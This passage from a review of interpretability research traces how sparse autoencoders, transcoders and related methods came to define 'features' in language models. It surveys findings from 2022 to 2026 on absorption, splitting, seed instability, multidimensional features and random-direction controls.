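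They were agnostic about whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description. But their terminology was less cautious, as they called the latents "learned features" and often just "features". Anthropic's announcement of *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) went further by calling the units that the method finds "features" and describing them as linear combinations of neuron activations. In the 2022 toy model, researchers started with a feature and asked whether the network had a direction for it, whereas in dictionary learning they started with a direction and had to test a hypothesis about which property it stood for.

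An advantage of starting from directions was that it could reveal properties nobody had thought to look for. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, while the dictionary of 4,096 latents had three. One responded more to letters and another more to digits, but the third at first seemed to follow no rule. Bricken and colleagues eventually noticed that it responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. This kind of splitting also made it doubtful that there was one correct number of features.

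### Sparse probes as parallel evidence

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (May 2023), Wes Gurnee and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting with over 100 properties they could label in text and looking for them in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, which are linear classifiers limited to at most k neurons of a layer. If a probe with k = 1 detects a property well, the layer may have a neuron dedicated to that property. If detection requires several neurons, each of which also responds to unrelated things, the property may be in superposition.

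"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" (2023) reported that combinations of polysemantic neurons in early layers represented compound terms such as "prime factors", while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to a single context, such as French text. This matches the mixture of shared and dedicated neurons in the toy models. Bricken and colleagues later found latents for "prime factors" and for French in their one-layer model, without having given the SAE those labels.

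Agreement between the two methods is useful because they have different weaknesses. Probes find only properties that someone has labeled, and a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the property. SAEs need no labels, but their latents depend on the size of the dictionary and the strength of the penalty. Neither method provides a list of features for checking the other. Bricken and colleagues described Gurnee's cases only as features that "may be in superposition".

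### Millions of latents

Applying the method to a commercial model was largely an engineering problem. Bricken and colleagues had estimated that an SAE with 100 latents per neuron, trained on one MLP layer with 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters. That SAE might cost more to train than the model itself.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. Each SAE explained at least 65 percent of the variance of the activations, meaning that its squared reconstruction error was at most 35 percent of the error from always guessing the average activation vector. In the largest SAE, only about 12 million latents were live, and the other 22 million or so never activated on the text the researchers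 used to check.

The latents covered far more abstract properties than those of the one-layer model, including sycophantic praise and others that the researchers considered relevant to safety, such as deception. The best-known latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held it far above its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. This shows that the latent's direction has a strong and specific effect, but it is weaker evidence of what the latent does at its usual values, since the model never reaches such extremes on its own.

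Variance explained is also a poor measure of how much of the model's computation the latents capture. A property that strongly affects the model's answer may account for little of the variance, and training an SAE on squared error does little to make it represent that property. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, published in June 2024 by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, showed how much the missing information can affect performance. Replacing GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents reduced its performance to that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power.

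Gao and colleagues had also changed the encoder. They replaced the L1 penalty with a rule that keeps the k largest latents for each activation vector and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active latents directly and avoids the shrinkage that made the latent in the worked example 1.9 instead of 2. *Gemma Scope*, a collection that Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released in the summer of 2024, avoided shrinkage with a function that sets latents below a learned threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. The collection contained more than 400 SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models, so researchers without the resources to train large SAEs could study latents too.

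Lieberum and colleagues warned that the total number of latents in their collection was not a count of features, because many latents in different SAEs overlap. The same caution applies to the 34 million latents in the SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers chose that number before training, and the number of live latents, 12 million, depends on it. Several latents may divide one property between them, as with base64. A count of latents can also be too low, since an SAE with fewer latents than there are features merges parts of correlated features, as Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging*. None of these studies could show that features outnumber dimensions simply by counting latents, because the researchers chose to give their SAEs more latents than dimensions.

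### From latents to circuits

A dictionary for one layer describes what the model represents there, but not how the model computed it. One could train an SAE before an MLP layer and another after it, but each connection between their latents would run through all of the layer's neurons, and its strength would vary with the input.

A transcoder avoids this by replacing the layer. It looks like an SAE, but it receives the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output. For MLP input x and output y, the transcoder computes f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e) and ŷ = W_d f + b_d, and training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖² plus a sparsity penalty. Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues applied transcoders to language models in 2024. Shi and colleagues class them as functional replacement methods because they imitate a layer's computation, not just its activations. The direct connection between a latent in one transcoder and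 a latent in a later one is the same for every input. It equals the dot product of the direction that the first latent writes and the direction that the second reads.

In March 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built on this in *Circuit Tracing* with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They called these latents features, which broadened the term again. A feature in the toy models had one direction for both reading and writing, while these latents have one direction for reading and a separate one for each layer they write to.

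For a given prompt, the researchers replaced the MLPs with the transcoder and kept the original model's attention patterns. They added error terms for the difference between the transcoder's outputs and those of the MLPs, so the reconstruction gave the same output as the original model. With the attention patterns and normalisation fixed, the influence of one latent on another is linear, and the researchers could draw these influences as a graph leading from the words of the prompt to the predicted token.

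In one example from a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contains a group of latents for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. When they suppressed the Texas latents in the original model and activated latents for California instead, it answered Sacramento. Such an intervention is stronger evidence than ablating a single latent, because it tests an intermediate step that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

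The error terms limit what such a graph can explain, since nobody knows what they represent. Ameisen and colleagues measured the problem with a replacement score, the share of the influence between the prompt and the output that passes only through latents. They reported a score of 0.61, so the other 39 percent passed through at least one error term. Even a perfect score would leave part of the computation unexplained, because the method takes the attention patterns as given and doesn't show why the model attended to one word rather than another.

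The Anthropic researchers judged that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. This judgment is subjective, and the researchers had every advantage in using the method. But unlike the earlier scores, it measures how often latents that people can describe individually together explain what the model did.

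## Findings that did not fit, 2024 to 2026

Researchers had come to call the latents of a trained dictionary "features", which made it hard to say that a latent was wrong. *A is for Absorption* separated the two terms again by reserving "feature" in its glossary for an idealised concept that the model represents and people can understand. A latent may or may not match such a concept. Most later criticism of dictionary learning relies on this distinction.

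### Latents with holes

*A is for Absorption* examined a task with clear right answers, naming the first letter of a word. One latent in a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma-2-2B activates on most tokens that begin with S. It detects these tokens with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases detected, and 1 is perfect.) But the latent does not activate on "short", even though the model can spell the word. A latent for variants of "short" activates instead.

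The researchers tested whether this second latent had taken over the missing information. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it is about five times as active on "short" as the main latent is on other words, so it adds a similar amount along the probe's direction. Ablating it made the model much worse at naming the first letter. When the researchers removed the S component from the latent's direction before ablating it, the effect disappeared. They called the second latent's takeover of this information feature absorption.

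The sparsity penalty encourages absorption when one feature implies another. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "is the word 'short'". Both have length 1, they are orthogonal, and the second feature is active only when the first is. The activation vector is therefore 0, f₁ or f₁ + f₂. Consider an SAE with two latents, no biases, and a number δ between 0 and 1 that sets the degree of absorption:

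- The encoder directions are f₁ − δf₂ and f₂.
- The decoder directions are f₁ and f₂ + δf₁.

For the vector f₁, the latents are 1 and 0, and the output is f₁. For f₁ + f₂, the latents are 1 − δ and 1, and the output is (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁, which again equals the input. The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the average L1 penalty (before multiplying by λ) is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀,

where p₁₁ is the probability that both features are active and p₁₀ the probability that only the first is. With p₁₁ = 0.1 and p₁₀ = 0.2, the penalty falls from 0.4 at δ = 0 to 0.3 at δ = 1, where the first latent is silent on every "short".

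This calculation lets the second decoder direction grow longer as δ rises, which SAE training usually prevents. If both decoder directions must have length 1, the second latent's activation has to rise to √2 at full absorption, and the penalty falls only to about 0.34, so the incentive to absorb is weaker but still there. This incentive doesn't depend on superposition, since the two features' directions are orthogonal.

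Small trained SAEs behaved as the calculation suggests. With four independent features, the SAE recovered all of them. When the second feature could appear only with the first, the second feature's latent absorbed the first's direction. When the second feature sometimes appeared without the first (5 percent of the time), absorption was partial, and the first feature's latent dropped from 1 to 0.67 on inputs that contained both.

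The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The average rate reached about 0.35 and increased with the width and sparsity of the SAE. These figures cover only first letters and depend on thresholds that the researchers chose by inspection. The measure stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has by then moved the letter information to another token. The researchers thought they had underestimated absorption, but Shi and colleagues note that nobody estimated the rate of false positives.

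Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) responded with a different training objective in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. A Matryoshka SAE contains a series of nested dictionaries, from a first group of latents up to the full dictionary, each including all the latents of the one before it. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation vector on its own, and training adds up the errors of all these reconstructions.

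The two-feature example shows why this helps. Suppose the first latent must also reconstruct the vector alone. For f₁ + f₂ it outputs (1 − δ)f₁, with a squared error of 1 + δ². Absorption now adds δ² to the error on such inputs and reduces the penalty by λδ, so the best δ in this family is λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the best δ is 0.1 instead of 1.

Bussmann and colleagues also looked at a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which now had its own latent. Shi and colleagues reported that Matryoshka training on Gemma-2-2B reduced first-letter absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity, but also reduced the explained variance by two percentage points.

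That is a large improvement on the problem the method was built to solve. There is less evidence that it recovers a model's features more generally. In models trained on board games, where researchers know many of the relevant properties, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs. Researchers also impose the nesting themselves, so a neat hierarchy of latents doesn't show that the model has one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same latents when training is repeated.

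### Units that change with width and seed

Researchers had known about splitting, in which a wider SAE divides one latent into several, since the base64 latents of 2023. Splitting can be harmless, as in one Gemma Scope SAE that has separate latents for words beginning with a capital L and words beginning with a lowercase l. A researcher who wants a single detector can combine them. It is harder to tell whether the finer latents reveal structure in the model or only lower the SAE's loss.

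Makelov and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review, showed that splitting can occur even without finer structure in the data. They drew data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there were only two features to find. A random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two latents, over a wide range of penalty strengths.

Leask and colleagues (2025) asked whether latents are canonical units, meaning a complete set of distinct parts that do not break down further. They tested completeness by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Shi and colleagues report that adding all the latents with no close counterpart in the smaller SAE lowered the squared error by about 10 percent, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. But Bussmann and colleagues recount that when the researchers doubled the size of an SAE, only about a third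 of the latents in the larger one represented new concepts. The others represented concepts the smaller SAE already had, but more sparsely.

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents break down further by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It explained 55 percent of the variance of 49,152 directions from a GPT-2 SAE, with about four active units per direction. Earlier work with this technique had split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

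These results count against treating any one dictionary as a list of basic units. They don't show that the smaller parts are the model's own units, because the second SAE analyses only the decoder's weights. Nobody tested whether the model uses "German" and "physicist" separately when it processes the name. A sparsity penalty rewards an SAE for giving a common combination its own latent, even if the model doesn't process the combination as one unit.

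Changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, can also change the latents an SAE learns, though studies differ widely on how much. Leask and colleagues trained two SAEs of 3,072 latents from different seeds, and 94 percent of the latents in the first had a counterpart in the second with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 percent of their latents across seeds. The two studies used different models, SAE widths and matching rules, so their figures are not directly comparable.

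Unstable latents, which do not recur between runs, may still carry stable information. Two runs might use different pairs of directions that span the same plane, or more generally different sets of directions that span the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in unstable latents. According to Shi and colleagues, these latents had weak individual effects and mostly responded to rare surface details, but they were concentrated in subspaces that did recur. The stable latents carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and prediction.

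This makes the disagreement between seeds less damaging, since most of what is lost appears to matter little. It also means that an unstable latent described in one run may have no counterpart in the next, even if both runs found the same subspace.

### Features that need more than one direction

In the toy models, each feature had one direction, and its value was a single number. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for exceptions. They counted a feature as multidimensional if it could not be split into parts that vary independently or into parts that never occur together. To find candidates, they grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions and examined what each group represented together.

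Some of the groups formed circles. In GPT-2 small, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in a two-dimensional subspace, and so did the months. If Monday is at angle 0 on a unit circle and the other days follow at equal steps, Tuesday and Sunday both have a coordinate of 0.62 along Monday's direction. A network could use that coordinate to tell how close a day is to Monday, but not whether it comes before or after. With both coordinates, it could add two days by rotating the circle, which it could not do with a single direction.

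The researchers tested two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Copying only the circular part of a layer's activations from one question to another had most of the effect of copying the whole layer, so the circle carried the information needed for the answer. This result doesn't prove that the models calculate by rotation. GPT-2 small also has clear circles, yet it answered only 8 of 49 day questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly.

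Circles might also arise from ordinary one-dimensional features. Shi and colleagues cite Prieto and colleagues (2026), who obtained a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated ones. This fits the 2022 toy networks, which placed correlated features side by side. The shape alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the model has one circular feature or twelve features that overlap with their neighbours.

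Gurnee and colleagues (2026) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a curved representation to decide when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters in the current line as a position on a curve in a low-dimensional subspace. Later computations transform the curve to compare this count with the fixed line width. Each dictionary latent is active over a limited range of counts, so together the latents divide the curve into sections.

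A label such as "about 40 characters into the line" may describe one of these latents correctly and still miss the quantity the model is tracking. Using more latents doesn't solve the problem. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) tested five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B and found that reconstructions of curved sets kept improving as they allowed more latents, far beyond the number of dimensions each set occupied. For the set representing calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents that responded to the last digit and others that responded to the decade.

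### What the dictionaries leave out

Every SAE leaves a residual, the difference between an activation vector and its reconstruction. In a separate study of 2025, Engels and colleagues measured how the residual shrinks as SAEs get wider. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted the unexplained share of the variance with the formula

0.186 + 2.708 × N^(−0.317),

where N is the number of latents. By this formula, going from 16,000 to a million latents lowers the unexplained share from about 31 to 22 percent, and no number of latents would bring it below 18.6 percent. That floor is an extrapolation from the widths they tested and applies only to this kind of SAE.

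The residual is partly predictable. Shi and colleagues report that a linear function of the activation vector predicted the residual's squared size well, with R² between 0.70 and 0.95 (1 would be a perfect prediction), and the residual vector itself less well, with R² between 0.15 and 0.72. Large SAEs also reconstructed poorly the same passages of text that small ones did. Engels and colleagues suggest that the residual contains features the SAE has not learned, errors the SAE introduces, and dense structure, which is present on most inputs. SAEs are poorly suited to dense structure because representing it incurs the sparsity penalty on most inputs.

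A direction can have high variance in a model's activations but matter little to its output. Braun and colleagues (2024) found a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 593 latents clustered around a single direction with very high variance. At positions after the first token, changing the activations along that direction barely affected the model's output. They trained another SAE to preserve the model's output and its activations in later layers, and that SAE used two latents for the same direction.

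A small component of a vector can also affect a model's output more than the rest of the vector does. In a second report from 2026, Gurnee and colleagues computed, for each token in a model's vocabulary, a direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token immediately or later. Combinations of 16 such directions typically accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance of the vector for a concept. When the researchers replaced this component with that of another concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. When they replaced the remainder instead, it did so in 5 percent. The experiment used a proprietary model, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication.

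### Controls with random directions

An SAE with random directions should fail any test that measures how well SAEs have learned a model's features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first checked this reasoning on artificial data, where they knew the features. They placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and level of sparsity. The data had 32 times as many directions as dimensions, compared with only twice as many when Sharkey and colleagues succeeded in 2022.

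When all features were equally common, TopK, the design Gao and colleagues had used on GPT-4, recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, a variant that fixes only the average number of active latents, recovered 3 of the 3,200 features while explaining about 67 percent of the variance. In a more realistic test, where some features were far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features in that test, while the other three designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

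The task is close to the limit of what is possible. The compressed-sensing formula k log(n/k) gives about 101 dimensions for k = 20 and n = 3,200, and the data had 100. TopK's success in the first test shows that the directions were still recoverable. The artificial features were also independent, so the experiment leaves out the correlations and hierarchies that cause absorption.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while restricting part of each one. In one control, the decoder directions kept their random starting values. In another, the encoder directions did. In a third, the "soft-frozen" control, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The paper summarises the comparison with these figures:

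| Test | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a named concept from one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one attribute without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

An interpretability score of 0.90 means little if an SAE with mostly random parts scores 0.87. But the controls are less random than they sound, because training could still adjust whatever the researchers had not frozen, including the thresholds at which latents become active. Training has even more freedom in the soft-frozen control, where a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction that training selects. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning.

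Results also differed between tests. When probes could use five latents instead of one, the controls fell 3 to 8 percent behind the trained SAEs. At a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama 3 8B, trained and restricted SAEs both had editing scores close to 0.5, so the test could not distinguish them.

Makelov and colleagues used a more demanding test, based on sentences like the one about Alice, Bob and the snack. They checked whether editing a few latents could have the same effect on GPT-2 small as copying activations from a sentence with different names. SAEs with frozen random decoders did much worse than trained ones. This test requires particular latents to control particular parts of a known computation, which random directions are unlikely to do.

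Training the transformer also clearly mattered in a study of chess. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a transformer that had learned to predict moves in chess transcripts, then used the SAEs' latents to reconstruct the board position. The best SAEs scored 0.85, compared with 0.01 for SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights. Linear probes scored 0.98, so the SAEs missed some of the board information in the activations.

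In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) calculated from the weights which tokens each latent promotes, rather than describing latents by the text that activates them. A latent passed their test if its top ten tokens were related, and about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models did. They then ablated latents that passed and compared them with similarly strong latents that failed. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, the latent that passed had a larger effect on the predicted token's score.

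This supports the calculated meaning of those latents, at least on the text that activates them most. The figure of a quarter is less informative, because Liu and Deng set their thresholds at the median of one layer. A latent that fails may also do something other than promote tokens, such as influence where the next layer attends. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, hardly any latents promoted related tokens, but many responded to related input tokens.

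On some benchmarks, a better score may not mean better recovery of the true features. According to Shi and colleagues, Chanin (2026) audited a benchmark on artificial data using an ideal dictionary, which had exactly the right directions and values for 4,096 of the 16,384 true features. On a measure of how well SAEs separate correlated concepts, this dictionary ranked below 11 of 35 trained ones.

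### Comparisons with simpler methods

AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2025), tested how useful SAEs are by comparing them with other ways of detecting and steering 500 concepts in Gemma 2 models. Linear probes and difference-in-means were among the best methods for detection. Difference-in-means takes the average activation vector on text with the concept and subtracts the average on text without it. Both methods need labelled examples, but they outperformed SAE latents with only small synthetic datasets.

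In the steering tests, a language model judged whether the output contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. On a scale from 0 to 2, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. A fine-tuning method that changes activations along one learned direction scored 0.543, difference-in-means 0.239 and SAE latents 0.165.

Part of the gap came from how AxBench chose the latents. It relied on automated labels, which describe when a latent is active and may reveal little about its effect on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose latents using labelled examples, and SAE steering then came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, though it remained below prompting. Shi and colleagues conclude that a steering score measures a dictionary together with the procedure used to select its latents. Jørgensen and Hansen's result restores some confidence in the directions, but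 their method requires labels, and part of the appeal of SAEs was that they need none.

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs have an advantage when data is scarce, classes are unbalanced, labels are wrong, or test data differs from the training data. Probes on SAE latents did best on some datasets, but on average they did worse than ordinary logistic regression in all four conditions. Adding SAE probes to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement.

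In March 2025, Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe on the activations worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompts absent from its training data. Probes limited to a few SAE latents did worse, especially on new kinds of prompts. The team that built Gemma Scope then made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

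All these comparisons start with an already named concept, which is where supervised methods are strongest. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2025) tried a task that depends on noticing an unwanted concept. Its classifier was trained to recognise professions from biographies in which gender perfectly predicted the right answer. A person then read the 67 latents that contributed most to the classifier in Pythia-70M and removed 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession.

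On balanced data, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 24 to 76 percent, while removing the same number of random latents had no effect. In Gemma-2-2B, accuracy for this group rose from 18 to 50 percent, and to 93 percent after the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited activations. The person knew the task, and the experiment covers only one misleading cue. Still, it shows that latents can help someone find and remove a cue without data labelled for it.

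### A scale for claims about features

Many of these disputes arise because researchers use evidence for one claim to support another. In their survey of September 2026, Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claims:

| Level | Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L1, representation | The activations contain information about the feature | Some readout does better than a guess that ignores the activations |
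| L2, accessibility | A stated kind of readout can recover the feature's value | The error stays within a stated tolerance |
| L3, identification | A method has found the feature's direction | The learned direction matches the true one, apart from order, sign and scale |
| L4, functional substitution | The reconstruction can replace the activations | The model behaves the same after the replacement |
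| L5, causal deployment | The feature affects behaviour in the way claimed | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | An account in terms of features explains the computation | The account correctly predicts the results of new interventions |

A claim can hold at one level and fail at a lower one. For example, Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 out of 129 two-choice questions correctly. Adding harmful intent to the questions reduced accuracy to 48 percent, and suppressing one refusal-related latent raised it back to 93 percent. Shi and colleagues count this as L5 evidence for that latent on those questions. The result doesn't establish L3, because a direction that only partly overlaps with the true one could have the same effect.

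The random-direction controls matter most for L3. Researchers had taken high interpretability and probing scores as signs that SAEs had found the model's own directions, but the controls show that SAEs can get these scores even if they learn little about directions. L3 is hard to establish by any method for a real language model because its true directions are unknown.

Evidence at L6 is scarce. The graphs from *Circuit Tracing* don't settle the question because they contain unexplained error terms. Anthropic researchers tried a more direct test in May 2026. They took groups of three to five latents with similar activating text but different effects, and asked a language model to pick the one that would steer a given prompt.

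The language model scored 0.457 when it ranked candidates from activating examples alone, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The score improved to 0.381 when the model was also given the later latents each candidate influenced, and to 0.355 when it was given the tokens each candidate promotes as well. Knowing the connections helped, but most of the ranking error remained. The near-chance first score suggests that the usual descriptions of latents, which rely on activating text, are little help in predicting which of several similar latents will change the output.

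### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights into components that each carry out part of the computation, rather than looking for the properties that its activations represent. *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, the 2025 paper that introduced the disputed example of compressed computation, set three requirements for these components. They must add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. In toy models, the method recovered the mechanisms the researchers had built in, including some in superposition.

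The smallest useful component is a rank-one matrix, which reads the activations along one direction and writes along another. Unlike an SAE latent, it has no threshold that switches it off, so it contributes whenever its reading direction is present in the input. Researchers must test which components the network needs for a given input, usually by scaling some of them down and checking whether the output changes.

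Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) made this check stricter. If their method marks a component as unimportant for an input, removing or reducing it, along with any combination of other unimportant components, should not change the output. They use an adversarial search to look for combinations that do change it.

This discourages splitting. Suppose a method divides one component into two equal halves, one assigned to text about Mondays and the other to text about Tuesdays. On Monday text, the Tuesday half should be unimportant, yet removing it would halve the component's contribution. The method would have to mark both halves as important for text about either day, so it gains nothing from the split.

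The researchers applied the method to a language model with four layers and about 67 million parameters, and divided its weights into 38,912 rank-one components. When they repeated the process with between half and four times as many available components, the number in use stayed between roughly 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders trained for comparison, the number of active latents grew with dictionary size. The stable count is the most direct answer so far to the problem of width dependence, although it doesn't prove that the components are the right ones.

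The strict requirement also holds only in part. Shi and colleagues report that after 320 steps of adversarial search, they still found combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal changed the output drastically. Mechanisms that involve several components have to be assembled afterwards. The model is also far smaller than those for which SAEs are available, and no outside group has yet audited the results.

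## Whether the toy models formed the concept or assumed it

The toy networks of 2022 showed superposition among features that the experimenters had chosen, so it is unclear whether the experiments helped form the concept of a feature in superposition or only illustrated an idea whose main parts were already built into the data. Four tests can help decide: whether the experiments drew distinctions that researchers were not already drawing, made superposition measurable, yielded predictions that could fail, and led to methods that nobody was using on such models.

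### New distinctions

Neuroscientists and deep-learning researchers had long spoken of "distributed representations", and Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the term covered two things. For example, a group of on/off neurons might have to represent 16 stimuli, made up of four shapes in four colours. A purely local code uses 16 neurons, one per stimulus. A more distributed code could break each stimulus into independent properties, with four neurons for shape and four for colour. Or it could use four neurons in total and assign each stimulus one of their 2⁴ = 16 patterns. In the toy model's terms, the eight-neuron code is decomposable and the four-neuron code uses superposition.

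The four-neuron code works only if the stimuli appear one at a time. If the stimuli coded 1100 and 0011 appear together, every neuron is on, which gives 1111, the code for a different stimulus. Elhage and colleagues noted that the probability of stimuli appearing together was not a central concept in the neuroscience they had read. In their own experiments, this probability largely determined whether features shared dimensions.

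"Toy Models of Superposition" drew a similar contrast with research on disentanglement, which tries to give each important factor in the data, such as rotation or lighting, its own dimension. That research often assumed a small number of factors. The toy model covers cases where many rare features matter little individually but a lot together.

The experiments did less to distinguish superposition from polysemantic neurons, because Anthropic researchers had already done so in June 2022, before the toy model appeared. They treated polysemantic neurons as an observation and superposition as a hypothesis.

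### A measure that needs known features

The toy model gave each feature a dimensionality, and its phase diagram showed when features begin to share dimensions, but the definition of superposition remained unsettled. Elhage and colleagues tested whether WᵀW is invertible. Shi and colleagues use a definition from Prieto and colleagues (2026), which requires that each feature's direction overlap with another's and that a single readout recover all the features to within a stated tolerance.

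Two features whose directions lie at 60 degrees in a plane are in superposition by the newer definition but not by the older one. Their directions overlap, though a linear map can still recover both features exactly. To distinguish such cases from real crowding, Shi and colleagues introduce the packing degree, the largest number of features that meet both conditions, divided by m.

One example is an antipodal pair whose features are either on or off, each on with probability p. A ReLU readout fails only when both are on, which leaves a share p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance unexplained. With a tolerance of 10 percent, both features count as recovered when p is at most 1/11, and the packing degree is 2. A linear readout always misses half the variance, so the same network then has a packing degree of 0.

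A count of features in superposition therefore means little without a stated readout and tolerance. It also requires the feature directions, which these definitions take as given. The toy experiments made superposition measurable in models whose features researchers already know. To measure it the same way in a language model, they first need a hypothesis about what its features are.

### Predictions that could fail

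The phase diagram was a risky prediction about toy networks, and it was partly wrong. The calculation left out the solution that confuses two features, and the boundaries changed with the activation function. But the main prediction, that rarer features are more likely to share dimensions, held up in the replications.

Predictions about other networks have been tested less. One concerned mixture-of-experts models, which divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks on each input. Elhage and colleagues reasoned that superposition is useful because an ordinary network computes every neuron on every input, although most features are absent. A mixture-of-experts model can have more neurons for the same amount of computation, so it should have less superposition. Four years later, Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

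The suggested link with adversarial examples has received more attention. Stevinson and colleagues (2026), whose experiments Shi and colleagues describe, studied small classifiers with a narrow linear layer. They used the overlaps between directions to calculate the most damaging change to an input. Attacks found by ordinary search closely matched this change, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the directions became orthogonal and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

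The evidence from larger image classifiers is mixed. Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstructed activations better in more robust networks, which they took as a sign of less superposition. Bereska and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of features from SAE latents and found that it could rise as networks became more robust. Both studies used SAEs as a stand-in for the unknown features, so it is hard to tell whether the prediction or the measurements were wrong.

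### The path to sparse autoencoders

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) give the most favourable account of the episode in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*. They want interpretability to use renormalisation, a framework from physics for describing a system at successively coarser scales. An appendix presents superposition research as the example to follow, in which a puzzling observation led to a hypothesis, then a toy model, and finally a tool for real networks. They propose to repeat this pattern with a toy model of renormalisation, so they have some interest in the story being a success.

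In their account, SAEs added the assumption that each activation vector involves only a few features. The evidence for this was that the latents were interpretable and that sparse combinations of SAE directions compressed activations more efficiently than PCA or random directions with matched statistics.

Greenspan and colleagues credit a close exchange between theory and experiment, ideas borrowed from compressed sensing, and speed. They say SAEs became a mainstream tool less than a year after the toy model. This slightly understates the time, since the two studies that established the method on language models appeared in September and October 2023.

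The toy model clearly influenced this work. Elhage and colleagues had suggested sparse coding as one way forward and described the obstacles. Sparse coding might require factorising a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens into a thousand times as many directions as there were neurons. They also warned that researchers would no longer have an easy way to know how many features to look for, which anticipated the later trouble with dictionary width.

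Dictionary learning had already been applied to word embeddings, and in 2021 Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Bruno Olshausen and Yann LeCun applied it to the hidden layers of BERT. The toy model's contribution was real, but smaller than introducing the method. It gave researchers a reason to expect more feature directions than dimensions and to put effort into finding them.

### How the meaning of "feature" changed

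Greenspan and colleagues also complain that researchers use "feature" inconsistently. Even their own appendix does this, describing the toy model's features first as vectors in the input space and then as directions in activation space. The table shows how the term's main meaning shifted.

| Year | What "feature" meant | What prompted this meaning |
|---|---|---|
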